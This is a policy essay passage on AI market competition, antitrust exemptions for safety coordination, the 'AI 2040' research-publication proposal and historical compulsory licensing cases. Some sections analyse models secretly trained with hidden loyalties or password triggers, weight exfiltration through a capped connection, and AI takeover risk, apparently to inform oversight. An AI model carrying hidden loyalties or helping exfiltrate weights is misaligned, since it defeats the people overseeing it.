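This part of the bill also has weaker safeguards. The exemption for sharing information explicitly does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, but the bill doesn't repeat this limit for agreements to delay. The one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists all three as still illegal without mentioning the difference. A company would struggle to convince a judge that it had fixed prices solely for safety. A boycott is easier to present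 as a precaution, for example if the leading developers all agreed not to let a certain start-up use their models.

The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't have to wait for its approval. The public could not see the notice, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. Publishing the notices after a few months and making each agreement expire unless renewed would fix many of these problems.

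In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, reject the idea that AI companies need an exemption to coordinate on safety. They were responding to the industry's wider campaign, which the article's subtitle calls "a ruse". They prefer a standards body with broad representation and government supervision, which would give smaller developers and outsiders some say in rules that the biggest companies might otherwise write for themselves. Such a body would probably be too slow to deal with a distillation campaign that moves to a new model within a day, but it could set the terms of a longer slowdown.

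The Trump administration has been hostile to the wider campaign too. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace, the FTC's chairman said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration. Congress was more receptive for a while. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

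Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Guidance is easier to change than a statute, although Just Security objects that it would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law.

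Companies lose little independence by sharing details of an attack, but they lose more by agreeing on when to release new models, because they then make that decision as one company. Such an agreement may still be worthwhile if the danger is real. But cooperation that succeeded in blocking distillation would also hold back the followers who are supposed to keep the leaders in check.

### People who cannot switch

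Having four developers to choose from protects an ordinary customer well against a bad deal, but it is less help to someone all four refuse to serve.

Suppose each of four developers refuses one applicant in ten. If they decided independently, all four would refuse only one applicant in 10,000. If they all used the same rule, all four would refuse the same one in ten. The real figure should be somewhere in between, because developers worry about the same dangers, answer to the same regulators and probably use some of the same warning signs.

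Cooperation on security could make developers more likely to exclude the same customers. To catch distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, developers might share details of suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of behaviour. A university laboratory wrongly flagged by one developer could then lose access to the others' models too, even if none of them had agreed to a boycott. A shared right of appeal would help the laboratory more than the entry of another developer that used the same list.

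Many people affected by AI are not its customers. If a welfare office uses a model to decide who gets benefits, the office can change supplier but the claimant can't. Competition will give the office a cheaper or more accurate model if it wants one, but it does very little for the claimant if the office mainly wants to reject more claims.

Having several developers does not protect against a government that can give orders to all of them. The three companies with the strongest public models are all American. In 2026 OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, as Just Security describes. Both measures may have been sensible, but a foreign hospital that relied on switching between two American developers could have lost access to both if the government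 had applied the same controls to each. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would have kept working, even if it was some months behind the strongest models.

Rivalry can even make it easier for a government to misuse AI. If only one developer had a model good enough for mass surveillance, its refusal to help would be a serious obstacle. If four developers had one, the government could offer the contract to another, and each developer would know that refusing might do nothing but enrich a competitor.

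## The case for publishing all frontier AI research

Competition between a few secretive developers protects some people much better than others, and it may not last. The AI Futures Project's alternative, Total Research Transparency, would require developers to publish nearly all frontier research, but not model weights. It is the most developed proposal for forced disclosure so far. It appears in *AI 2040*, a long scenario from July 2026 that describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do.

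### Part of a deal to slow AI down

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of AI, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explained the deal's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Governments prevent runaway loops in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.
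- Developers publish their research.
- Companies in several countries reach the frontier.
- If the deal collapses, the new computing power built under it is destroyed.

Kokotajlo expects the first two principles to lead to the third, because others can catch up when the leaders slow down and publish what they know.

Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Each government could see the other side's research and object to anything that looked dangerous, and the two would negotiate over whether to ban it. Publication would also make it easier to catch anyone who broke a ban, since researchers worldwide could search the records.

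Kokotajlo used to think openness was a bad idea. He expected it to cause an intense race that someone careless or power-hungry would win, and he thought the best protection was for well-meaning people to build AGI first. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he explained that he had changed his mind, partly because the race was happening anyway. He also argued that secrecy would work better against the American public than against the Chinese government, pointing out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. And he had come to believe that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

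His recommendations at that point were much milder than those in *AI 2040*. Companies would publish the test scores of their best internal models and their reasons for thinking those models safe. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they used internally, and let employees criticise the safety arguments in public without permission. These measures would have shown rivals how good the leader's models were, but not how to build them.

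### What the public would see

*AI 2040* separates inference data centres, which serve customers, from research data centres, which develop models. Inference data centres run finished models that regulators have approved. Anyone can send in a request, but only a verified answer can come out, which keeps the weights inside. Training runs and experiments take place in research data centres, and this work becomes public. Several companies would own research data centres on the same campus, and American and Chinese monitoring equipment would check that each company logged what it did.

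The logs would go into three databases:

| Database | What it holds | Who can look at it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the models' internal calculations, much of the training data and some training settings | Nobody, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out | Researchers physically inside the security boundary |
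| Transparent public | A record of everything that enters or leaves the data centre | Everyone |

Anything in the transparent internal database can become public if someone asks for it. For instance, a critic could have an AI system search the database and write a short report on how a company trained its model to answer political questions.

Outsiders could also buy computing time in the research data centres and get the same access as the company's own researchers. They could run experiments on a half-trained model or follow a training run, but they couldn't take a copy of the model with them.

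Customers would keep some privacy. For most everyday and business uses, a company could run a model without keeping any record of the conversation, although only models behind the frontier would qualify for the strictest privacy protections. Companies would have to log riskier work, such as designing robots or chip-making equipment, or doing research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. Guards would physically carry all these logs, and some of the records companies kept of everyday use, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

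### One megabyte a second

The plan would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte a second to protect the weights. People would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and a copy of everything sent out would go into a free public archive.

The time a file takes to leave is its size divided by the cap:

- A new algorithm that fits in 50 kilobytes of code takes a twentieth of a second.
- A company's whole codebase, at 50 megabytes, takes 50 seconds.
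- A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. It needs 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, even if nothing else leaves in that time.

A thief who could hide the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than six years to get them out, and the model would be obsolete by then. Taking over the whole connection would be quicker, but other users would notice within minutes that they couldn't send anything out. The cap doesn't cover the connection that carries finished weights to the inference data centres, which has to be much faster and needs its own protection.

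The cap also hinders distillation less than it hinders outright theft. At roughly four bytes a token, one megabyte a second is about 21.6 billion tokens a day, slightly more than Nathan Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. The transparent internal database would include the models' written reasoning, so a rival that won enough of the auction could collect the same material that Anthropic and OpenAI now try hard to hide. This would help followers catch up, as the plan intends, but some of the models' abilities would leak even if their weights did not.

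Other kinds of progress would hardly spread. The AI Futures Project's examples are huge libraries of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and methods that work only on particular chips or at enormous scale. A lagging developer could read exactly how a leading one had trained its model and still lack much of what it needed to do the same.

### Three alternatives

The AI Futures Project also considers two ways to continue frontier research with less publicity, and one option that would stop it. Its leakage estimates cover algorithms reaching covert projects, which would develop AI in secret outside the deal.

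| Proposal | Who sees the research | Large training runs continue | Algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | Nearly everything is open to the public | Yes | About 67 per cent |
| Filtered Transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary, with redacted reports for everyone else | Yes | About 47 per cent |
| Algorithmic Security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and can't send information out | Yes | About 14 per cent |
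| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | Not applicable |

The percentages are very rough guesses. The group says its members aren't security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are. Publication doesn't reach 100 per cent because some progress consists of large datasets that stay in the opaque database. Filtered Transparency leaks nearly half because researchers go home at night and can memorise algorithms. Algorithmic Security prevents this by keeping researchers on site, but then people outside can't really supervise the work.

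If these guesses are right, publication leaks only about 1.4 times as much as the filtered version, so the extra leakage looks fairly small. But if good security could reduce the filtered version's figure to 10 per cent, publication would leak nearly seven times as much. Much of the case for publication therefore depends on how much the filtered version would leak, which nobody knows well.

The group chose publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Officials would have to decide which training methods were too dangerous to allow. If research stayed secret, many of the experts they could consult would work for the companies they were regulating. Rival companies could check one another's claims, but they might all prefer weak rules. If the evidence were public, academics, charities and courts could examine it too.

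Publication might also discourage some safety research. A company has less reason to look hard for bad behaviour in its own model if it knows everyone will see the results. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a real disadvantage of publication. Under Filtered Transparency, only auditors and a few other companies would see the results.

### Whether publication would spread power

The group's argument that publication would prevent a few people from gaining too much power has four premises:

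1. Secret algorithms are the leading developers' main advantage over their competitors.
2. If those algorithms were public, other companies could catch up.
3. A small group is less likely to dominate if companies in many countries have similar models.
4. Open training records would expose hidden loyalties.

The biggest weakness of this case is that publishing algorithms doesn't give anyone more chips. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, raised this objection in a critique that the AI Futures Project answered point by point in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier cited Epoch AI research suggesting that better algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018.

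Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and its secret methods get three times as much out of each chip. Its overall advantage is 30 to 1. Publishing the methods reduces that to 10 to 1.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. It also found that companies' share had grown quickly while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk.

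The deal would reduce this gap by other means. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, gives the scenario's figures. Before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's computing power, China has 8 per cent and everyone else has 12 per cent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 per cent, so American capacity falls from ten times China's to less than twice China's. Outsiders can also rent time in the research data centres, though renting enough for a frontier training run would still be very expensive.

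So the power argument is much stronger for the whole deal than for a law that only forced companies to publish. Followers are only months behind without such a law, which suggests that today's secrets don't hold them back for long. Publication could become more valuable if AI systems took over AI research and a leader's methods improved several times faster than everyone else's. But the leader would then also have the most computing power for using any published improvement.

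Krier also disagrees that the deal would spread AI. He thinks the way to spread it is to encourage people to build and use AI products, and he compares relying on a limit on progress to using rent control to increase the housing supply. He adds that forced publication would weaken the incentive to invent better algorithms. The AI Futures Project agrees that it would, but calls this "a feature, not a bug" because it wants fewer new algorithms. It thinks AI as capable as the best human experts would spread quickly enough anyway.

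Krier is mostly concerned with how widely people use AI, whereas the premise is about how many companies can build it. Slowing the leaders gives followers time to catch up, even if customers wait longer for better products.

Krier's other objection is that the deal would give states the means to control research and repress people. He points out that states have been responsible for more of history's horrors than companies have. The group replies that an American president can already commandeer a company or block the release of its models. Publication would let citizens and foreign governments see more of what officials now see in private.

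This is a fair point about publication, but publication is only part of the deal. Permanent monitoring equipment in every large data centre would make surveillance easier, even if the government already has strong emergency powers. If more parties held advanced AI, it would be harder for one company to dominate, but that alone would not stop two governments from cooperating against their own citizens.

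Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed after China had learned the leaders' algorithms, China might win the resulting race, which he thinks would probably lead to a single global dictator. He doesn't consider this decisive, because he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI taking over by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance. But a plan to spread power can end up concentrating it if a country that catches up then overtakes everyone else.

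### Looking for hidden loyalties

Publication has a clearer advantage against hidden loyalties, such as a model secretly trained to favour an executive. Today, a company's executives control the records that could expose this kind of training. Under *AI 2040*, American and Chinese monitors would both make sure that the company recorded its training runs, and anyone could search what was public. An executive would have to hide the attempt from two rival governments as well as the public.

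However, most of the training data would be in the opaque database. A member of the AI Futures Project acknowledged this in the discussion below the reply to Krier, saying that outsiders would get nearly all the code but would have to rely on AI systems to audit most of the data. Those systems could have hidden loyalties themselves, so using several from different developers would help.

Another participant in the discussion would rather have the weights than the code and data, because more of the existing techniques for looking inside models need only the weights. Reinforcement learning strengthens this objection, because someone who read all the practice problems and scoring rules still might not be able to predict how the model would behave in other situations.

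The AI Futures Project answers that code and data are far easier to check than weights, which are still mostly "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". It also thinks publishing weights would help criminals more than publishing code and data would. Training a finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes much less computing power than building a new model from public code.

The plan allows both approaches, because outsiders could run experiments on models inside the research data centres. They could give a model many chances to favour a suspected beneficiary and compare its behaviour at different stages of training. They might miss a loyalty that appeared only after a secret password, but they would be much more likely to find it than a customer is today.

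### What METR learned from confidential access

Some of the best practical evidence for publication comes from METR, which recently produced a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part in the project, and the person who ran it described it on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make about the risk before sending the companies questions, and each question had to have an obvious connection to that argument. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

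Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the information behind the report, because companies could still demand redactions. During one test of a company's defences, only one METR employee knew what was happening, and he hid it from his manager for three weeks. Once a wider group could discuss the findings, it quickly raised considerations the small team had missed.

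METR's experience shows that confidential access can make an investigation worse even when company staff are helpful. With full publication, METR could look for problems it hadn't thought to ask about. But an auditor with the right to inspect whatever it wanted and consult more outside experts would avoid many of the same problems, so the experience doesn't prove that everyone needs to see the training code.

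The writer supports total transparency but thinks METR will probably have to settle for less. Total transparency would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Boaz Barak of OpenAI was also positive about the general direction. Barak disagreed with parts of *AI 2040* but liked its emphasis on sharing information and spreading AI, rather than pursuing safety by restricting frontier models to laboratories, governments and chosen partners.

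### Doubts about the deal

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of *AI 2040*, published a critique called "Selective Optimism". According to Mowshowitz, Ngo mainly wanted a slower handover of power to AI systems. Ngo also doubted that AI would transform the economy as quickly as the scenario depicts, and complained that readers can't easily tell which events the AI Futures Project recommends and which it included for realism. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, pointed in reply to a supplement that separates the hopes from the predictions.

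The difference between hoping for good decisions and predicting them matters for publication, because a government might publish everything and still make terrible decisions about what to ban. In the scenario, governments mostly make good ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* defends this approach by saying that the plan is meant as a floor, so that when a politician proposes another AI policy, people can ask whether it leads anywhere better. That use of a scenario is reasonable, but it doesn't make good decisions more likely.

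The blogger 1a3orn welcomed the idea of letting outsiders understand how companies train AI, but found the rest of the deal incomplete. 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an episode that the scenario sets in 2031, when a Chinese company publishes early results on a method that would let models keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. Publication reveals the disagreement, but the deal has no procedure for settling it.

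A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea, but that the deal would improve on the present situation even without one. 1a3orn answered that countries would hesitate to sign, because each would be giving its main rival the power to wreck much of its economy, with no agreed way to resolve a dispute before the rival used that power. This seems right, and publication could make such disputes more frequent because each side would see much more to object to.

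1a3orn also doubts that China would want the deal. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up anyway, they have little reason to accept such intrusive inspections. The group concedes that this would weaken its argument, but notes that the United States would then have more reason to sign.

Finally, 1a3orn thinks the plan would do more to keep research open than to protect customers from surveillance. Its strictest privacy rules would cover at most the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. Weaker rules would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion could operate with no such protection. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running one on their own computers. A hospital that relied on an open-weight model to avoid depending on foreign companies would have to use an old one.

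The group replied that the deal would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private computing. It had been similarly flexible about Total Research Transparency, which one member called "NOT a load bearing part" of the wider plan. Filtered Transparency would be easier to negotiate, and governments could adopt it as a compromise.

80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project gives this deal or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance. The group expects the leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose publication. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. If the United States began by forcing its companies to publish, Chinese companies would get American methods before China had promised anything in return.

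### Publication cannot be undone

One reader objected that governments should prefer policies they can change later, since nobody knows yet whether openness or tight security is safer. A government that keeps a training method secret can still publish it next year, but if it publishes the method and then changes its mind, its rivals will already have copies.

Publishing all research is hard to reconcile with reversibility, one of the four principles of the AI Futures Project's plan. The project wants the United States and China each to be able to destroy the other's new computing power if the deal breaks down. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. If both sides carried out their threats, American capacity would return to about ten times China's, according to Davidson. But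 China would keep everything it had learned from the published research.

Davidson also points out that publication would leave a growing stock of known but forbidden techniques. Companies could keep researching new algorithms as long as they published them, and governments would then decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. It would also have far more chips than it could have used before the deal, unless its rival destroyed them in time. Davidson calculates that a runaway loop could then run about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040 than if it had happened before the slowdown.

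He leans towards an alternative in which governments first stop building more chips and let algorithms improve slowly. They could allow more chips later, whereas people would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. But this approach would require better security to keep the new algorithms away from covert projects, which is hard to reconcile with full publication.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is to limit how many dangerous algorithms anyone discovers. Its proposed deal would steer companies towards improving their models with more computing power instead, and publication would remove much of the reward for finding a secret breakthrough. If this worked, there would be fewer discoveries that governments later regretted publishing.

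A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* wanted instead to make it a crime to share advanced AI research without permission, much as the United States has restricted sensitive work on radar. American and Chinese officials would watch each other's laboratories, but the public wouldn't see the results. Kokotajlo's side objected that this would make it harder for people to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient new algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

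Keeping research secret can have permanent consequences too. If a developer used a hidden lead to take control of a government, publishing its algorithms afterwards could not restore the old balance of power.

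## What forced sharing does to investment and innovation

Unlike the AI Futures Project, most governments would mind if forced publication made companies spend less on finding better algorithms. A law meant to give people more choice could leave them with worse AI if companies stopped paying to develop new models.

The incentive objection is that forced sharing makes research less profitable. A developer pays for research and training before it knows whether the model will be any good, and earns the money back by selling something its competitors can't yet match. If it has to share its discoveries, competitors can offer much the same product without having paid for the research, and the price falls towards the cost of running the model. A developer that expects this will invest less, and if every company waits for someone else to make a discovery, it won't get made.

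### How sharing could increase innovation

Forced sharing could also increase innovation, because most research builds on earlier research. Engineers who start from the leader's best method don't have to spend months rediscovering it, and they may find uses for it that the leader would not have pursued.

A secure monopolist also has less reason to innovate than a newcomer does, an idea that goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a month from its current model. A better one would cost $1 billion to develop and earn $150 million a month for a year. The monopolist would gain only $50 million a month, or $600 million in all, because the new model's earnings would replace the old one's. That is less than the development cost, so the monopolist wouldn't build it. A newcomer with no old model would gain the full $1.8 billion, which is enough to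 justify the investment. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

The effect disappears if the monopolist expects a newcomer to build the better model, because it will then lose its old earnings anyway. Forced sharing could create that threat by teaching newcomers enough to compete. But the newcomer also needs to profit from its improvement for a while, and a law that made everyone share everything immediately would take away that profit too.

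The economists Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit modelled an economy in which every company must license all its patents for a fee. In the model, more companies catch up with the leader in their industry and compete to overtake it, which increases research. But each leader keeps its position for less time, which reduces research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser point out in *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (2017) that theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

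The incentive objection already applies, but the replacement effect is mainly a concern for a future in which one AI developer pulls far ahead, because none has a secure monopoly in 2026.

### A model that costs $2 billion

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on training a model that will be obsolete in 12 months. After running costs, the model earns $200 million a month while no rival can match it and $100 million a month afterwards. Over the year, it earns:

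$1.2 billion + ($100 million × months unmatched)

If the developer has to disclose the model on day one and rivals can use it immediately, it takes in $1.2 billion but loses $800 million overall. If it discloses the model after six months and nobody catches up sooner, it takes in $1.8 billion and loses $200 million. If it doesn't disclose the model but rivals catch up on their own after three months, it takes in $1.5 billion and loses $500 million.

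None of these cases covers the cost. The developer needs eight months without a match to break even. But the result changes a lot if the model earns more while it is unmatched:

| Monthly earnings while unmatched | Disclosure on day one | Rivals catch up unaided after three months | Disclosure after six months | Nobody ever catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | −$800 million | −$500 million | −$200 million | +$400 million |
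| $300 million | −$800 million | −$200 million | +$400 million | +$1.6 billion |
| $400 million | −$800 million | +$100 million | +$1 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| $500 million | −$800 million | +$400 million | +$1.6 billion | +$4 billion |

If rivals would catch up after three months anyway, the developer needs about $367 million a month until then to break even. If it expects less, it won't train the model with or without a disclosure law. If it expects more, having to disclose on day one would turn a profitable model into one that loses $800 million. Requiring disclosure after six months would make no difference to this developer, because its rivals would already have caught up.

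The first column of results never changes, because a developer that discloses on day one has no unmatched months. It can break even by earning about $167 million a month after rivals have matched it. A company with loyal customers and plenty of chips might manage that. Another company might do so by collecting about $67 million a month in licence fees from its rivals, although the rivals would probably pass some of the fees on to their customers.

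The result also depends on what the developer has to share. If rivals got the training recipe but not the weights, they might still need three months to train their own model. Publishing the recipe on day one would then cost the developer nothing on this model, but it would cost the developer later, when rivals used the same methods in their next models.

These figures leave out failed projects. If one training run in five produced nothing worth selling, each success would have to earn $2.5 billion to cover the failures too. The developer earning $400 million a month with a three-month lead would then lose money even without a disclosure law.

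AI developers keep training models even though their rivals are only months behind. They may still earn enough after rivals catch up, or their investors may be accepting losses now in the hope of large profits later. In the second case, a permanent duty to share could discourage investors because it would reduce those later profits, even if it cost developers little on the current model.

### Fast and slow catch-up

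In the example, the leader loses $100 million for every month sooner that the law lets rivals match its model. Disclosure on day one therefore costs the leader $100 million if rivals would otherwise have done so after one month, and $1.2 billion if they would have needed the whole year.

Governments face a dilemma because forced sharing adds more where technology spreads slowly, but it also does more there to discourage the leader from investing. If rivals catch up within months anyway, sharing does the leader little harm but also adds little, which is a reason not to require it.

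Much of the profit the leader loses may go to customers as lower prices, so its loss isn't necessarily a loss to society. Customers gain from earlier sharing unless it comes so early that the developer decides the model isn't worth training, in which case they get none of the model's benefits.

The dilemma is less severe if the people who use the shared technology don't compete with its developer, because they can gain a lot without taking customers from it. This happened after one of the largest compulsory licensing orders in American history.

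### Bell's patents after 1956

In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System provided most of the telephone service in the United States and made over 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric, but settled for much less in January 1956. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free, though it could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. It also had to stay out of nearly every business except telecommunications.

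Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied what other companies did with the patents. Inventors who build on an earlier patent have to cite it even if the licence is free, so citations roughly measure follow-on innovation. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 others from the same years and technologies that had received the same number of citations.

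The two groups drew similar numbers of citations until 1954, when Bell offered compulsory licensing to settle the case. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited every hundred Bell patents about 13.5 times a year, 17 per cent more than the expected 11.5. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had agreements to use Bell's patents, and they didn't start citing them more often. This makes it less likely that citations rose simply because Bell's technologies had become more fashionable.

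Most of the increase came from individual inventors and small, young companies, whose citations rose by 32 per cent. Everyone else's rose by 6 per cent, which could have been chance. Before the settlement, Bell had preferred to exchange licences with companies that had useful patents, and start-ups had few to offer.

Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications, the market the government had wanted to open. A company that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone had hardly anyone to sell it to, because Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Outside telecommunications, Bell supplied technology but didn't sell products, so newcomers could find customers without taking any from Bell. The version of the study published in 2020 also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

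Bell built on its own patents slightly less than before, but the fall was less than a third of the increase among other companies. This is weak evidence that forced sharing doesn't discourage research, because regulators set Bell's prices to give it a steady return on its capital, so it could keep paying for research. Bell could also still earn royalties on new inventions. Watzinger and colleagues doubt that most companies would react so mildly. Bell also reduced how much it had to share. From early 1955 it delayed its pending patents so that more of them would be issued after the cut-off date for free licensing.

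Bell had started licensing the transistor in 1952, while the lawsuit was still going on. Over 100 people from 40 companies came to a nine-day symposium, which included a visit to the factory, and 30 companies then paid $25,000 each in advance for a licence. Citations to transistor patents began to rise in 1953, by an estimated 52 per cent, and didn't jump in 1956 when the licences became free. The estimate may be too high because the transistor was an exceptional invention, but the timing suggests that access and instruction mattered more than avoiding the royalty.

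### German chemistry after the First World War

American chemists had got much less help with German technology a generation earlier. The United States confiscated German-owned patents during the First World War, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used nearly 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939 to compare 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms took out at least one licence with about 6,900 in which they took out none.

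Patenting by American inventors increased by about 20 per cent in the licensed fields relative to the others. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no such increase. The size of the effect depends on which fields are counted, because the patent office lists many patents under several fields. When Moser and Voena left out fields used only for cross-references, the estimate fell to 8 per cent and could have been due to chance, although each extra licence was still clearly associated with more patents.

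The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. At a trial in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug by following the German patents. The German company BASF had left critical details of the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia out of its patent application, and American firms took nearly ten years to reproduce the process. The increase in patenting by the chemical company Du Pont associated with its own licences was about four times as large as the increase associated with other firms' licences. Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields it already planned to work on, but the pattern fits the idea that companies learn mainly by making the product.

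In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), the working-paper version of their study, Baten, Bianchi and Moser looked at what happened to the original owners. They collected 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany and compared 101 fields in which Americans had licensed German patents with 111 in which they hadn't. After 1918, German inventors' patent applications rose by 28 per cent in the licensed fields relative to the other fields. The increase was 17 per cent for patents that the owners paid to renew for at least five years, a sign that the patents were valuable.

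The 50 German firms whose patents Americans had licensed increased their patenting in those fields by 91 per cent compared with other German firms. The increase was largest in fields with little prior competition, as the replacement effect would predict.

So losing exclusive rights didn't stop these companies from inventing, and it may even have spurred them on. However, patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918. The companies had also lost only their American patents and kept their German ones. Moser and Voena suggest that compulsory licensing may do little harm to incentives when it is a one-off response to an emergency. A company that had lost its patents because of a world war had little reason to expect the same for its next invention.

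### Xerox and the Japanese copier makers

A 1975 settlement with Xerox came closer to a permanent rule, because it covered patents Xerox received until 1981 as well as those it already had. Xerox had about 95 per cent of the American market for plain-paper copiers and had refused to license its technology to competitors. Under the settlement, any company could license three of Xerox's copier patents for free, and more for a fee of at most 1.5 per cent of revenue.

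Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, divided patents from 1970 to 1985 into 2,210 narrow technologies and compared those in which Xerox had owned a larger share with those in which it had owned a smaller one. After the settlement, other firms filed about 160 more patents a year than they otherwise would have. The increase was only 1.4 per cent, but the technologies covered many products besides copiers.

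The gains came in the monopolist's own market, unlike in the Bell case. Xerox's patents had been the main barrier to competitors, and a company that could use them could sell copiers to any office. From 1972 to 1977, the price of plain-paper copiers fell by more than 30 per cent. *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), from Charles River Associates, the consultancy where Mamrak works, concludes that compulsory licensing works best where patents are the main barrier and the entrants are well placed to use them.

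Nearly all the additional patents came from established Japanese companies that already had experience with copier technology. They concentrated on smaller, cheaper desktop machines, which Xerox had neglected. Patenting by American firms did not increase significantly, and Japanese start-ups didn't benefit either. American customers gained from the competition, but an American government that wanted to help its own manufacturers would have been disappointed.

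Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer patents a year than a comparison group made up mostly of Siemens. That may overstate the fall in its research, since a company has less reason to patent something it will have to license. Even if Xerox's research fell as much as its patenting, the increase among other firms was at least five times as large.

Mamrak leaves open whether the case discouraged companies in other industries. American authorities have imposed compulsory licences in more than 100 cases since the 1940s, so one more probably didn't change many companies' expectations. A new law covering every frontier AI developer would be much harder for companies to ignore.

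### From patents to AI secrets

Competitors can already read a patent, and a compulsory licence gives them permission to use what it describes. Forcing an AI developer to publish a training recipe would give competitors knowledge they didn't have, which could help them more but would also take more from the developer. Court orders that made Microsoft share software protocols and Google share search data are a closer comparison in this respect.

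Scherer writes in *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* that patents mattered little to most large companies' decisions about research spending. That may help explain why Bell and Xerox kept inventing after they lost control of their patents. AI developers might react more strongly to losing their secrets, because secrecy often protects a training method from being copied. The patent studies could therefore greatly underestimate the effect of forced sharing on AI investment.

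An AI developer also has more ways to avoid sharing than Bell had. Bell could delay its pending patents, but it couldn't hide those already published. Engineers at an AI company could write less down. If the duty to disclose began when a model went on sale, the company could use the model internally for longer first.

The benefits of forced sharing are also uncertain because companies need know-how to use what is shared. Even if an AI company with no frontier experience learned to use a published recipe in two years, much faster than the American chemists did, the leaders would have moved on to better methods by then. Engineers from the leading company could speed up the learning, as Bell's did with the transistor, but a legislature would find it hard to make them teach well.

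The best followers in AI are more like the Japanese copier makers. They already have skilled staff and their own models, so they could probably use a published method within months. But the companies that would benefit most from disclosure are also the most likely to catch up without it.

The Bell case suggests that forced sharing could benefit other industries more. A biotechnology company might use a frontier developer's training methods to build a model of proteins without taking many of the developer's customers. But there would be fewer such opportunities than after the 1956 settlement, which kept Bell out of other industries, because AI developers sell general-purpose models to almost all of them.

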